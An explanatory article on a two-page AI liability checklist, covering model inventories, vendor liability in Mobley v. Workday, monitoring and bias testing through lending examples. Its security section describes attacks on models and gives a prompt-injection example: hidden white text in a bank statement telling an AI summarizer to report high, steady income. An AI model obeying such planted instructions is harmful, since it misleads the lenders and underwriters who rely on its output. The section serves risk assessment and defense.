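# "Ten Questions on AI Risk": a checklist for gauging an organization's AI liability

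## What the checklist asks, who wrote it and where its questions came from

"Ten Questions on AI Risk" is a two-page checklist that helps an organization see where its use of AI could lead to lawsuits, fines and reputational damage. bnh.ai, a law firm that specialized in AI, prepared it with the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington privacy policy nonprofit. It suits lawyers and risk managers, who are often responsible for software they did not help write.

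Liability is legal responsibility for harm or for breaking a rule, and it can lead to damages, fines or orders from a court or regulator. A model is a program that learned from data to produce scores, predictions, recommendations, text or actions. An organization that uses a model in its work is a deployer, whether or not it built the model. A hospital that licenses software to rank patients for extra care is a deployer, and so is a bank that buys its credit scores from a vendor.

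The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was thinking mainly of deployers like this, which run models that someone else built. In *Ten Questions on AI Risk*, the post that introduces the checklist, FPF wrote that these companies take on managing and controlling the models, often without the technical staff to do it. The hospital may never see the data its software was trained on, but it still decides which patients get the extra care, and a patient with a complaint will probably go to the hospital first.

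By subject, the ten questions cover:

- the models themselves: how many the organization uses (question 1), how it documents them and how many people they affect;
- checks on the models: audits, including audits of their security, then monitoring while the models are in use, and tests for bias;
- preparation and outside help: plans for AI incidents (failures of a model, or attacks on it, that cause or could cause harm), the published standards the organization follows, and its use of outside experts.

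FPF described the questions as an initial guide for companies to use while building a model and afterwards. It said that no single answer would fit everyone and encouraged companies to adapt the questions to their own products and operations. This makes the checklist easy to start using, but it also leaves the level of detail to the person answering, who can complete it with vague replies.

### Who wrote it

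FPF credited the document to bnh.ai, in collaboration with FPF, and named no individual author. Its post has no byline or date. The checklist must have been written after December 2019, when two senators sent the letters its questions draw on, and no later than April 2021, when FPF gave a copy to a committee of the Vermont legislature.

It is easy to be confused about who wrote the checklist, because Andrew Burt, then managing partner of bnh.ai, was also chief legal officer of Immuta, a company that sells software for controlling access to data. FPF had already published two papers with Immuta, and Burt helped write both, as did Brenda Leong, who worked on AI at FPF. "Beyond Explainability" (June 2018) is about managing the risks of machine learning models, and "Warning Signs" (September 2019) is about the privacy and security harms such models can cause. The checklist covers much of the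 same ground, and Burt and Leong may well have helped write it. But Immuta's name is not on it, and nothing in print establishes that either of them wrote it.

Leong was Senior Counsel and Director of AI and Ethics at FPF, according to *Brenda Leong*, her biography at the law firm ZwillGen, which lists the post without dates. She later became managing partner of Luminos.Law, formerly bnh.ai. She now directs ZwillGen's AI Division, which runs audit and testing processes that she and her team pioneered at Luminos.Law.

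### The senators' letters

The questions go back to letters that Democratic senators Cory Booker of New Jersey and Ron Wyden of Oregon sent in December 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, Humana, Cigna, Aetna and Blue Cross Blue Shield. The senators also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Wyden's office announced the letters in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. The senators were responding to a study in the journal *Science*, which, Healthcare Dive reported, found that bias in a widely used algorithm cut the number of Black patients it picked for extra care by more than half.

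An affiliate of UnitedHealth had built that algorithm. *U.S. Senators Target UnitedHealth, Humana, Aetna, Cigna, BCBSA with Algorithm Bias Inquiry* (Shulas, 2019) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that it "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That may well have been true, but two New York state agencies still opened inquiries. A model can do exactly what its makers specified and still create legal exposure if they specified the wrong thing. The exposure can also extend beyond the maker. Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* cites industry experts who pointed out that an algorithm's effect depends heavily on how hospitals and doctors apply it.

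Eddy reports in *Senators urge health orgs to combat racial bias in AI algorithms* that the letter to the companies contained six questions, some with many follow-ups, and a request for answers by December 31. Shulas listed seven of the senators' points. Fierce Healthcare reported one more, about the make-up of development teams, and Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) reported another, about the number of algorithms in use. Here are the main points alongside the checklist.

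| Subject | What the senators asked the companies | In the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | How many algorithms do you use to automate predictive health care decisions? | Kept, as question 1 |
| Reach | How many people do the algorithms affect? | Kept |
| Bias | What do you do to keep them free of bias, and are any in use now biased? | Kept |
| Audits | How often do you audit them for bias? | Kept, with security audits added |
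| Performance | Do you compare results before and after adopting an algorithm? | Nearest match is monitoring |
| Development teams | Do diverse teams develop the algorithms? | Left out |
| Stopping | Will you halt biased algorithms until you have removed the bias? | No evident match |
| AI incidents | No reported question | Added: response plans |
| Outside yardsticks | No reported question | Added: published standards and outside experts |

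The additions broaden a set of questions about one harm into a checklist that a company in any industry could use. The senators cared about discrimination against patients, but a company's lawyers also have to worry about theft of a model, leaks of the data behind it, and who responds when a model fails.

The omission of the halt is more interesting. As Shulas reported it, the senators wanted each company to commit to stopping biased algorithms immediately where it could, and to devoting enough resources to investigate and fix those that were hard to stop. The checklist has no equivalent, so a deployer could complete it, discover that it runs a biased model, and keep running it. The texts differ partly because the senators wanted public promises, while a company's lawyers first want to understand its exposure. Even so, a deployer that finds a fault and does nothing may be in a worse legal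 position than before it looked, because a plaintiff can now argue that it knew. Anyone using the checklist would do well to add the senators' question at the end.

### The law in the background

Booker and Wyden had already tried to legally require companies to answer questions like these. In April 2019 they introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York sponsored a House version. Federal Times' *Democrats want feds to target the ‘black box’ of AI bias* (2019) compared the idea to federal checks under car hoods and audits of banks. According to *US lawmakers introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the bill would have covered companies with annual revenue above $50 million, companies holding data on at least a million people or devices, and data brokers.

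The bill's main tool was the impact assessment, a written evaluation of an automated decision system. A company would have had to examine the system's accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. According to the trade magazine FCW (2019), the FTC would have had two years to write the detailed rules, and discrimination resulting from automated decisions would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice. That classification matters for liability because the FTC already has power to act against such practices. The assessment covered security as well as bias, so the checklist's move beyond bias had a precedent in the senators' own work.

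Congress did not pass the bill. On February 3, 2022, the sponsors introduced a new version that directed the FTC to write regulations and hire more staff to enforce them, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The next version, introduced in September 2023, extended to generative AI used for critical decisions, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2023), whose summary in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) describes duties for companies that sell AI systems as well as those that use them. Both versions lapsed when their Congresses ended. Wyden introduced another in 2025, which will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

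The FTC published its own advice in April 2020, in a post called "Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms" by Andrew Smith, then head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. Smith told companies to be open about their use of AI, to explain their decisions to the people affected, and to test for discrimination before using an algorithm and periodically afterwards. For instance, a company that refuses someone credit because of an algorithm should be able to give the specific reasons. Smith also advised companies to protect their algorithms from unauthorized use and to consider using independent standards or expertise to check their work. These last two points closely match material in the checklist that is missing from the senators' reported questions.

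Smith's post was non-binding advice, but it carried weight because three statutes already applied: the FTC Act (which bans unfair or deceptive practices), the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The FTC published a blunter post on the same theme in April 2021. Enforcement priorities have since shifted with changes of administration, but all three statutes are still law in late 2026. So although the failure of the Algorithmic Accountability Act left deployers without a general federal duty to assess their models, they can still be liable for what the models do.

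### How early was it?

FPF justified the checklist by saying that general toolkits for overseeing AI were not yet broadly available, which was only partly right. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve had already told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have someone independent validate them, monitor them in use and apply the same care to models bought from vendors. Canada's government had a directive on automated decisions from 2019, with a scored questionnaire that sorted systems into four impact levels. Singapore published a model framework for private companies in 2019 and added a self-assessment guide in January 2020.

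The Federal Reserve wrote its guidance for banks, and the Canadian directive bound federal departments. Any company could use Singapore's guide, but it was much more detailed than the two-page checklist. The checklist's advantages were its brevity and its focus on liability under American conditions. A retailer's general counsel with no data scientists could get through it in a meeting. Most of its ideas were not new, and a bank with a working model risk program would have recognized several of the questions.

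Later question sets were far more detailed. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *QB4AIRA*, drew on five established AI risk frameworks to build a bank of 293 questions, ranked by priority and sorted under Australia's AI ethics principles. It covers much that ten questions must miss, but it takes a team to use. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) is closer in purpose to the checklist. It offers a preliminary liability questionnaire for providers of AI systems, written with a proposed European directive in mind, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The paper cautions that a self-assessment can indicate the level of liability risk but cannot put a figure on it, and that it needs proper risk and compliance work around it. The same must be true of a shorter list, so a deployer that answers all ten questions will know better where a claim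 might come from but not how much it would cost.

There seems to be no study of whether the checklist changed any company's behavior or whether its users faced fewer claims. Its only visible use outside FPF and bnh.ai was in Vermont, where FPF submitted it to the House Committee on Energy and Technology in April 2021. The committee was then considering H.263, a bill on how the state develops, uses and buys automated decision systems, but the bill never left the committee. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to State development, use, and procurement* (2021) shows hearings from March to May and ten witnesses, including state technology officials and former members of a state AI task force, with none listed as coming from FPF.

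A second bill, H.410, became law in 2022. Lucy Rogers, a committee member who helped steer the state's AI legislation through the House, had spoken of savings and efficiency for government but also of discrimination and risks to privacy, the advocacy group VPIRG reported in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*. The law set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence in the state's technology agency and required an inventory of the automated decision systems that state government uses, which is much the same task a company faces in question 1. There is no evidence that the checklist influenced the law, and the idea of an inventory was not unique to FPF.

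## Listing the models, documenting them and counting the people they affect

Question 1 is how many models the organization uses. The count includes models that feed their output into other models, and third-party models, which the organization bought, licensed or uses through another company's service. To answer, an organization needs a model inventory, which is a maintained list of every model in use with its purpose, owner, inputs and documentation.

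In a hypothetical example, a lender's general counsel asks the data science team how many models the lender has. The team says 14, counting only the models it built. Purchasing records then show 9 more bought from vendors, so the first count missed almost four in ten of the lender's 23 models.

Purchasing records have gaps too, because they leave out free tools and an invoice for a software package may not mention the model inside it. Software logs, which record the programs and web services that staff connect to, can catch free tools, but not the ones people use on their own phones. A staff survey can find those if people are willing to admit to them, but people may not recognize a model when they use one. A loan officer, for example, may think of an income estimate as just a number on the screen. It makes sense to use all three methods.

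Someone should also check each entry before it goes on the list. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Model governance and model inventory management under E-23* (2026) recommends confirming the model's owner, its approved uses, and the inputs and other systems it depends on.

One of the lender's 9 bought-in models shows why question 1 includes models that feed other models. It estimates people's incomes and passes the estimates to two of the lender's own models, one that scores loan applications and one that sets credit limits. If it underestimates the incomes of people with irregular pay, both of the lender's models will treat them as poorer than they are. The lender could test its own two models, find a fault in each, and not realize that both faults come from the income estimates.

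### What to write down

Question 2 is about documentation. A good record is enough for someone who has never seen the model to understand what it does, who is in charge of it and what would break without it. *Beyond Explainability*, by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, recommends recording a model's objectives and assumptions, the outcomes to avoid, the limits on its use, the people or systems that will rely on its output, and how to take the model out of service. The lender's record for the income estimator could look like this.

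| What to record | Entry for the income estimator |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the monthly income of loan applicants and existing customers |
| Output | A dollar figure, with no reasons attached |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Data | Bank transactions; training data unknown, request sent to vendor |
| Assumptions | Regular deposits are income; recent months are typical |
| Dependencies | Needs the bank data feed; supplies the loan model and the credit-limit model |
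| Limits on use | Credit decisions only, never hiring |
| If switched off | Staff ask for pay slips, and decisions take longer |
| Location of the file | Compliance folder, open to lawyers and data scientists |

The location of the documentation matters because lawyers need to find it before they can use it. A weak answer to question 2 is that the vendor has the documentation, or that the person who built the model knows how it works, because the vendor could go out of business and the person could leave.

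Lending is a clear example of the legal exposure here, because lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. A lender that says "Your income is too low" has given a poor reason if the applicant's income is actually sufficient and nobody at the lender knows where the income figure it used came from.

Burt and colleagues point out that records of testing can also serve as proof that a company tried to avoid harm. But a plaintiff can often obtain the same records in a lawsuit, so some lawyers may prefer to keep little in writing. Keeping few records seems like a mistake for a model that affects credit, since the lender would then have little to show a court or a regulator.

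### How many people, and how badly

Question 3 asks how many people the models affect. The lender's staff wrote "nobody directly" for the income estimator, because no customer ever sees its output. But the loan model uses that output to score 60,000 applicants a year, and the credit-limit model uses it for 200,000 customers. Adding these together would count some people twice, so the calculation is:

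people affected = applicants + customers − people who are both

The estimator affects 260,000 people if none of the applicants are already customers, and 200,000 if all of them are. The lender could find the true figure by matching names across its two databases.

The lender should also state what period its count covers. People generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in that time the loan model could score 300,000 applications. Some people will apply more than once, so the lender should count applications and applicants separately. It should also count the 60,000 people the model affects, rather than the dozen underwriters who may use it.

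Materiality is how much a model matters to the organization and to the people it affects. It depends on how severe the harm could be as well as how many people are affected. Burt and colleagues compare a model that recommends movies with one used in medicine. An organization can accept more unknown risks in the movie model, because a bad recommendation wastes someone's evening at most. They suggest deciding how closely to review a model based partly on its materiality, the quality of its training data and how well anyone can explain its results.

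It is safer to review a model closely if either its reach or the severity of its effects is high than to multiply the two into a single score. With a single score, a movie recommender with enough users could outrank a model that refuses people loans. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has a similar flaw. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two, so a very unlikely catastrophe and a trivial problem that is almost certain to happen both score 5. The income estimator has both high reach and high severity, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the loan model it feeds, even though the lender at first thought it affected nobody.

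### Who answers for a model you bought

The deployer is usually held responsible first, and an applicant the lender rejects has probably never heard of the vendor that supplied its income estimator. It is less settled whether the vendor is also liable, and the main US case on this is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employment discrimination laws do not cover a software vendor.

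Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in July 2024. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she noted that the laws define an employer to include its agents. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday part of their own job, namely rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

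Lin's reasoning drew on cases that did not involve AI. In 1982, for example, an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher retirement payments for men. She focused on the function the employer had delegated, regardless of whether a person or a program carried it out.

In the same order, the court repeated that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. A vendor there is liable for its own conduct, so a deployer shouldn't assume that plaintiffs will sue the vendor instead of the deployer.

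The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes the main issue as disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Less than a month before Lin's decision, President Trump had told two federal agencies to stop using that theory, but private plaintiffs can still sue on it. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported.

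More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did, and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

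One of Workday's arguments shows why an inventory should be detailed. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Each customer chooses which features to switch on, and Workday contrasts 112 employers that enabled a disputed feature with nearly 500 that did not. All of these employers would have Workday in their purchasing records, whether or not they enabled the feature. An employer that also recorded which features it used, from what date, and what recruiters did with the scores would be much better able to answer a claim.

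### What to put in the contract

A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The lender could ask the income estimator's vendor for:

- a description of the training data, with test results for different groups of people;
- the names of any other companies' models inside the product;
- notice before the vendor changes the model;
- the right to have an outsider test it;
- prompt notice of failures and attacks, and help with complaints and lawsuits;
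- an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the lender's losses if the model leads to a legal claim.

Test results and notice of changes are probably worth more than the indemnity, because they can help the lender avoid a claim. The indemnity only moves the cost of a claim to the vendor. Customers can still sue the lender, and a small vendor may not have the money to pay.

Vendors may be unable to provide all this. From May 2027, new guidance will require Canadian banks and insurers to manage the risks of models they buy, and Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting this requires. If the vendor won't describe its training data, the lender can test the estimator on past applicants whose real incomes it knows. If the vendor won't allow that, the lender should probably buy a different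 estimator.

### The models nobody listed

FPF's Sara Jordan told Vermont legislators that organizations may lack technical information about the systems they use. Many large companies don't even have a full list of those systems. Larridin's *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI* describes a 2026 survey of more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Only 38% had a complete inventory of the AI applications in use. Larridin sells software for measuring AI use, so it benefits from a low number, but leaders have little reason to make their companies look disorganized.

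Unapproved use by staff is one reason why these lists are incomplete. Estimates of it vary widely:

- Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees at large organizations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of the IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
- BlackFog, a security company, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US and found that 49% used tools their employer had not approved, IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reported.
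- Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed US adults in August 2025 and got 59%, according to MarketingProfs.

The surveys asked different people different questions. Lenovo asked about IT oversight, while the other two asked about approval, and an employee whose company has no AI policy could reasonably say that nobody had approved their AI use. All three relied on what people were willing to admit. Even the lowest figure would mean a fifth of the workforce uses AI that the IT department doesn't manage.

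An inventory based on purchasing records will miss free versions of tools, which 58% of the people who used unapproved tools relied on in the BlackFog survey. Asking managers what their teams use may miss the managers' own tools. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Promising that nobody will get into trouble for an honest answer would help.

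### Chatbots and agents

The question "How many models?" was easier to answer when each model did one job. A general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, can do thousands. One underwriter at the lender might use a chatbot to edit emails, and another might use it to summarize applicants' bank statements. Both uses would count as one model, although only the summaries could lead the lender to refuse someone a loan.

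Listing uses instead of models fixes this, but the list gets long. ModelOp's *The Expanding AI Enterprise 2026*, based on a survey of 100 AI leaders, found that companies most commonly had 101 to 250 AI uses, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. A list of uses can also hide which ones share a model. If the chatbot's supplier updates the model, every use of it may change on the same day.

Each use that affects people should probably have its own row, with a column for the model behind it. Minor uses, like tidying up emails, can share a row. The income estimator would then have two rows, one for loans and one for credit limits, and anyone could see that both depend on the same vendor.

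Agents are even harder to count. An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions by itself, such as sending messages or changing customer records. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* points out that anyone can now create an agent, and that agents can create more agents. A count could be wrong within the hour. It is more useful to list what each agent may read, change and send, who is responsible for it, and whether it may create others. Any agents it creates can share its entry if their permissions are no wider than its own.

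Regulators have not agreed on which models their guidance should cover. In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that told banks to keep an inventory of their models. Inventories remain a core part of the new version, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, deliberately kept the definition of a model broad in its *Guideline E-23* after companies asked for a narrower one.

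The Canadian approach is safer for a deployer to copy, even in the United States, because the US exclusion only affects guidance on managing models. Credit law still applies to the decisions, so if an agent turns down a loan application, the lender must give the applicant a reason.

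## Auditing and monitoring models, and measuring bias

Question 4 covers security audits of models, questions 6 and 7 cover audits and monitoring more generally, and question 8 covers bias. An audit examines a model against stated criteria at a given time, while monitoring continually checks its inputs and outputs while it is in use. For all four questions, it matters who does the checking, because people tend to judge their own work leniently.

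### Who does the checking

Burt and colleagues recommend dividing the work among three groups, which they call lines of defense. The builders write down a model's objectives and assumptions and test the model. Validators, who are data scientists from other projects, review that work with lawyers. Periodic reviewers then check at least every six months whether the assumptions still hold. Burt and colleagues also want the reviewers to have authority to take a model out of use, which the ten questions don't cover.

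A small lender can do this without hiring many people. The data scientist who built its fraud model could validate its loan model, and vice versa. The income estimator's builders work for the vendor, so the lender has to supply its own validators and reviewers.

The phrase "three lines of defense" comes from auditing, but much of the thinking comes from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means that informed, objective people criticize a model and can get it changed. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst may be right about a flaw but lack the influence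 to get it fixed.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, is less strict. It still calls for effective challenge and says banks should generally validate a model before using it. But it lets banks decide when to review their models, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it.

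The lender can choose how often to review the loan model. Every six months seems reasonable, but the model scores about 30,000 applications in that time, so the lender can't rely on reviews alone.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that partly fills the gap the new guidance leaves for generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It does not bind banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, but it shows what examiners may look at. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have new questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

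The OCC suggests basing the level of scrutiny on what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By that standard, the lender should audit its underwriter's use of a chatbot to summarize bank statements.

### Attacks and leaks

Question 4 requires more than an ordinary security audit, which checks whether outsiders can break into a company's systems. An attacker can sometimes learn what data a model was trained on, or change how it behaves, without breaking in. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019) describes five such attacks. Here is what each could mean for the lender.

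| Attack | What the attacker does | What the lender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Works out from a model's outputs whether a person's data was used to train it | Revealing that someone once borrowed money, or failed to repay it |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the outputs | Revealing borrowers' incomes or debts |
| Model extraction | Uses the outputs to build a copy of the model | Losing its scoring method to a competitor or fraudster |
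| Poisoning | Slips false data into the training data | Approving bad loans, or refusing a group the attacker has targeted |
| Evasion | Designs an input that the model will misjudge | Approving a fraudulent application |

These attacks can work with very little access. In one model inversion experiment that Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues cite, researchers recovered an image of a person's face using only the person's name and access to a facial recognition system.

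Many of these attacks depend on seeing a model's outputs, so the simplest protection is to limit who sees them and to watch for unusual numbers of queries. The lender could tell applicants its decision but not their exact score. But it has to give reasons when it refuses someone, and explanations can help an attacker reconstruct a model.

Generative models have made some attacks easier. The law firm Orrick warns of attackers who disguise harmful inputs as normal prompts, or who use questions that seem legitimate to extract protected data. Another attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A loan applicant could add white text to a bank statement, instructing any AI that reads it to describe their income as high and steady. The underwriter would see a normal-looking statement and a misleading summary. The risk is greater with an agent, which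 might follow a hidden instruction to change a customer's record.

One way to look for weaknesses like this is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues recommend having staff or outsiders try published attacks on any model that is important or open to the public. This will find known weaknesses, but a model that passes may still be unsafe. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but attacks tailored to each defense got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

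A good answer to question 4 should therefore state which attacks the testers tried, how long they had, whether they could adapt their attacks to the defenses, and what the company fixed afterwards. Citing a passed penetration test is a poor answer if the testers only attacked the company's network.

### Before release and afterwards

For question 6, the most important audit is the one before release. The lender should test the loan model on applications its builders didn't use, preferably from a later period, and see how it handles extreme values. Under SR 11-7, banks were also supposed to check how a model's results affected any other models that used them. That check would have been useful for the income estimator, which feeds two of the lender's models.

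An audit can also be an empty exercise. In *AI Audits* (2023), Leong, Evan Selinger and Albert Fox Cahn take seriously the worry that companies will exploit vague requirements to pass without a meaningful review, though they also explain why many people see audits as essential to governing AI. One safeguard is to write down, before the audit starts, what would count as failing.

Question 7 is about monitoring, but its follow-up repeats question 6's follow-up about audits, which looks like a drafting error. A company could answer by describing its audits again, without revealing that nobody monitors its models between audits. It would be better to ask what the company measures, how often, and who has to act when something changes.

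One thing to measure is data drift, which happens when the data a model receives stops resembling the data it was trained on. Suppose that 10% of the people in the loan model's training data had irregular pay. The lender then starts advertising to delivery drivers, and the share among new applicants rises to 25%. Lenders often measure this kind of change with the population stability index:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

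Here the two categories are irregular and regular pay:

(0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) + (0.75 − 0.90) × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.16

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is a major change, so 0.16 is worth investigating. It doesn't show that the model is wrong, but the lender already has reason to worry about how the income estimator treats irregular pay, and the share of applicants with irregular pay has more than doubled.

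The lender should also monitor outputs, such as the weekly approval rate. It can't wait to see who repays, because repayment could take years, and it will never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Another useful sign is how often underwriters overrule the model. Under SR 11-7, frequent overrides often meant that the model needed revising.

Alerts only help if someone responds. Burt and colleagues recommend sending them to both the person responsible for the data and the data scientists who maintain the model, and keeping a record so that reviewers can see how staff responded. A record showing that staff ignored an alert for months would be strong evidence for a plaintiff.

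### The study behind question 8

The study that prompted the senators' letters shows how a model can pass one test for bias and badly fail another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined software that picked patients for a program of extra care. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others who scored above the 55th percentile.

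The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated that cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

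The test was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, with H for health and R for the score, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

This means average health at any given score should be the same for both groups, but it wasn't. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

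When the researchers tested costs instead of health, the algorithm looked fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm treated this lower spending as a sign of better health. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients could explain the lower spending.

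The researchers estimated the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital has to decide what its aim is, and it might accept this result if the aim is to help sick people.

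Human review did little to help. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So a company shouldn't assume that having a person make the final decision takes care of bias.

The study covered one hospital, and the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But the blood pressure and laboratory results support the same conclusion.

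The lender can run the same kind of test on its income estimator, using past applicants who sent in pay slips. Suppose the estimator estimates that some of these applicants earn $3,000 a month. If their pay slips show that those in one racial group earn $3,050 on average and those in another earn $3,500, the estimator is biased against the second group, even though it never uses race.

### The lender's approval rates

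The most common test of outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, the rate of favorable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the most favored group. Here are the loan model's results for a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Approved | 28,800 | 5,400 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |

The ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. This is below the 0.80 "four-fifths" guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978 for judging hiring tests. To reach 0.80, the lender would have had to approve 48% of group B, or 5,760 people, which is 360 more than it did.

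Lenders often borrow the four-fifths guideline, but a ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. A lender could investigate further by comparing applicants with similar debt-to-income ratios.

| | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 36,000 | 4,500 | 70% |
| High debt | 12,000 | 7,500 | 30% |

People with similar debts now have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and the whole gap comes from group B having more people with high debts. How well this defends the lender depends on the income estimator, which supplied the incomes in this calculation. If it underestimates irregular pay, and more people in group B have irregular pay, some of them are in the high-debt row by mistake. The lender would then be using biased income estimates to excuse a biased approval rate, much as the hospital algorithm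 looked fair when judged by cost.

A ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out discrimination either. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but the lender refuses people in the second group five times as often. An underwriter could also deliberately turn down a few people because of their race without bringing the ratio below 0.80.

The number of applicants matters too. A 15-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance with 60,000 applicants, but it easily could be with 80 applicants in group A and 20 in group B.

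US lenders generally can't ask about race except for certain loans, such as mortgages, so to measure bias they often estimate it from people's names and addresses. The lender should record how it made these estimates, because errors in them can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

### What the law now counts as discrimination

Until recently, the lender's ratio of 0.75 would have been an obvious concern for federal regulators. Since 1977, the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test", which applied disparate impact to credit. Mobley is using the same theory against Workday. The lender could defend a practice by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't meet as well in a less harmful way.

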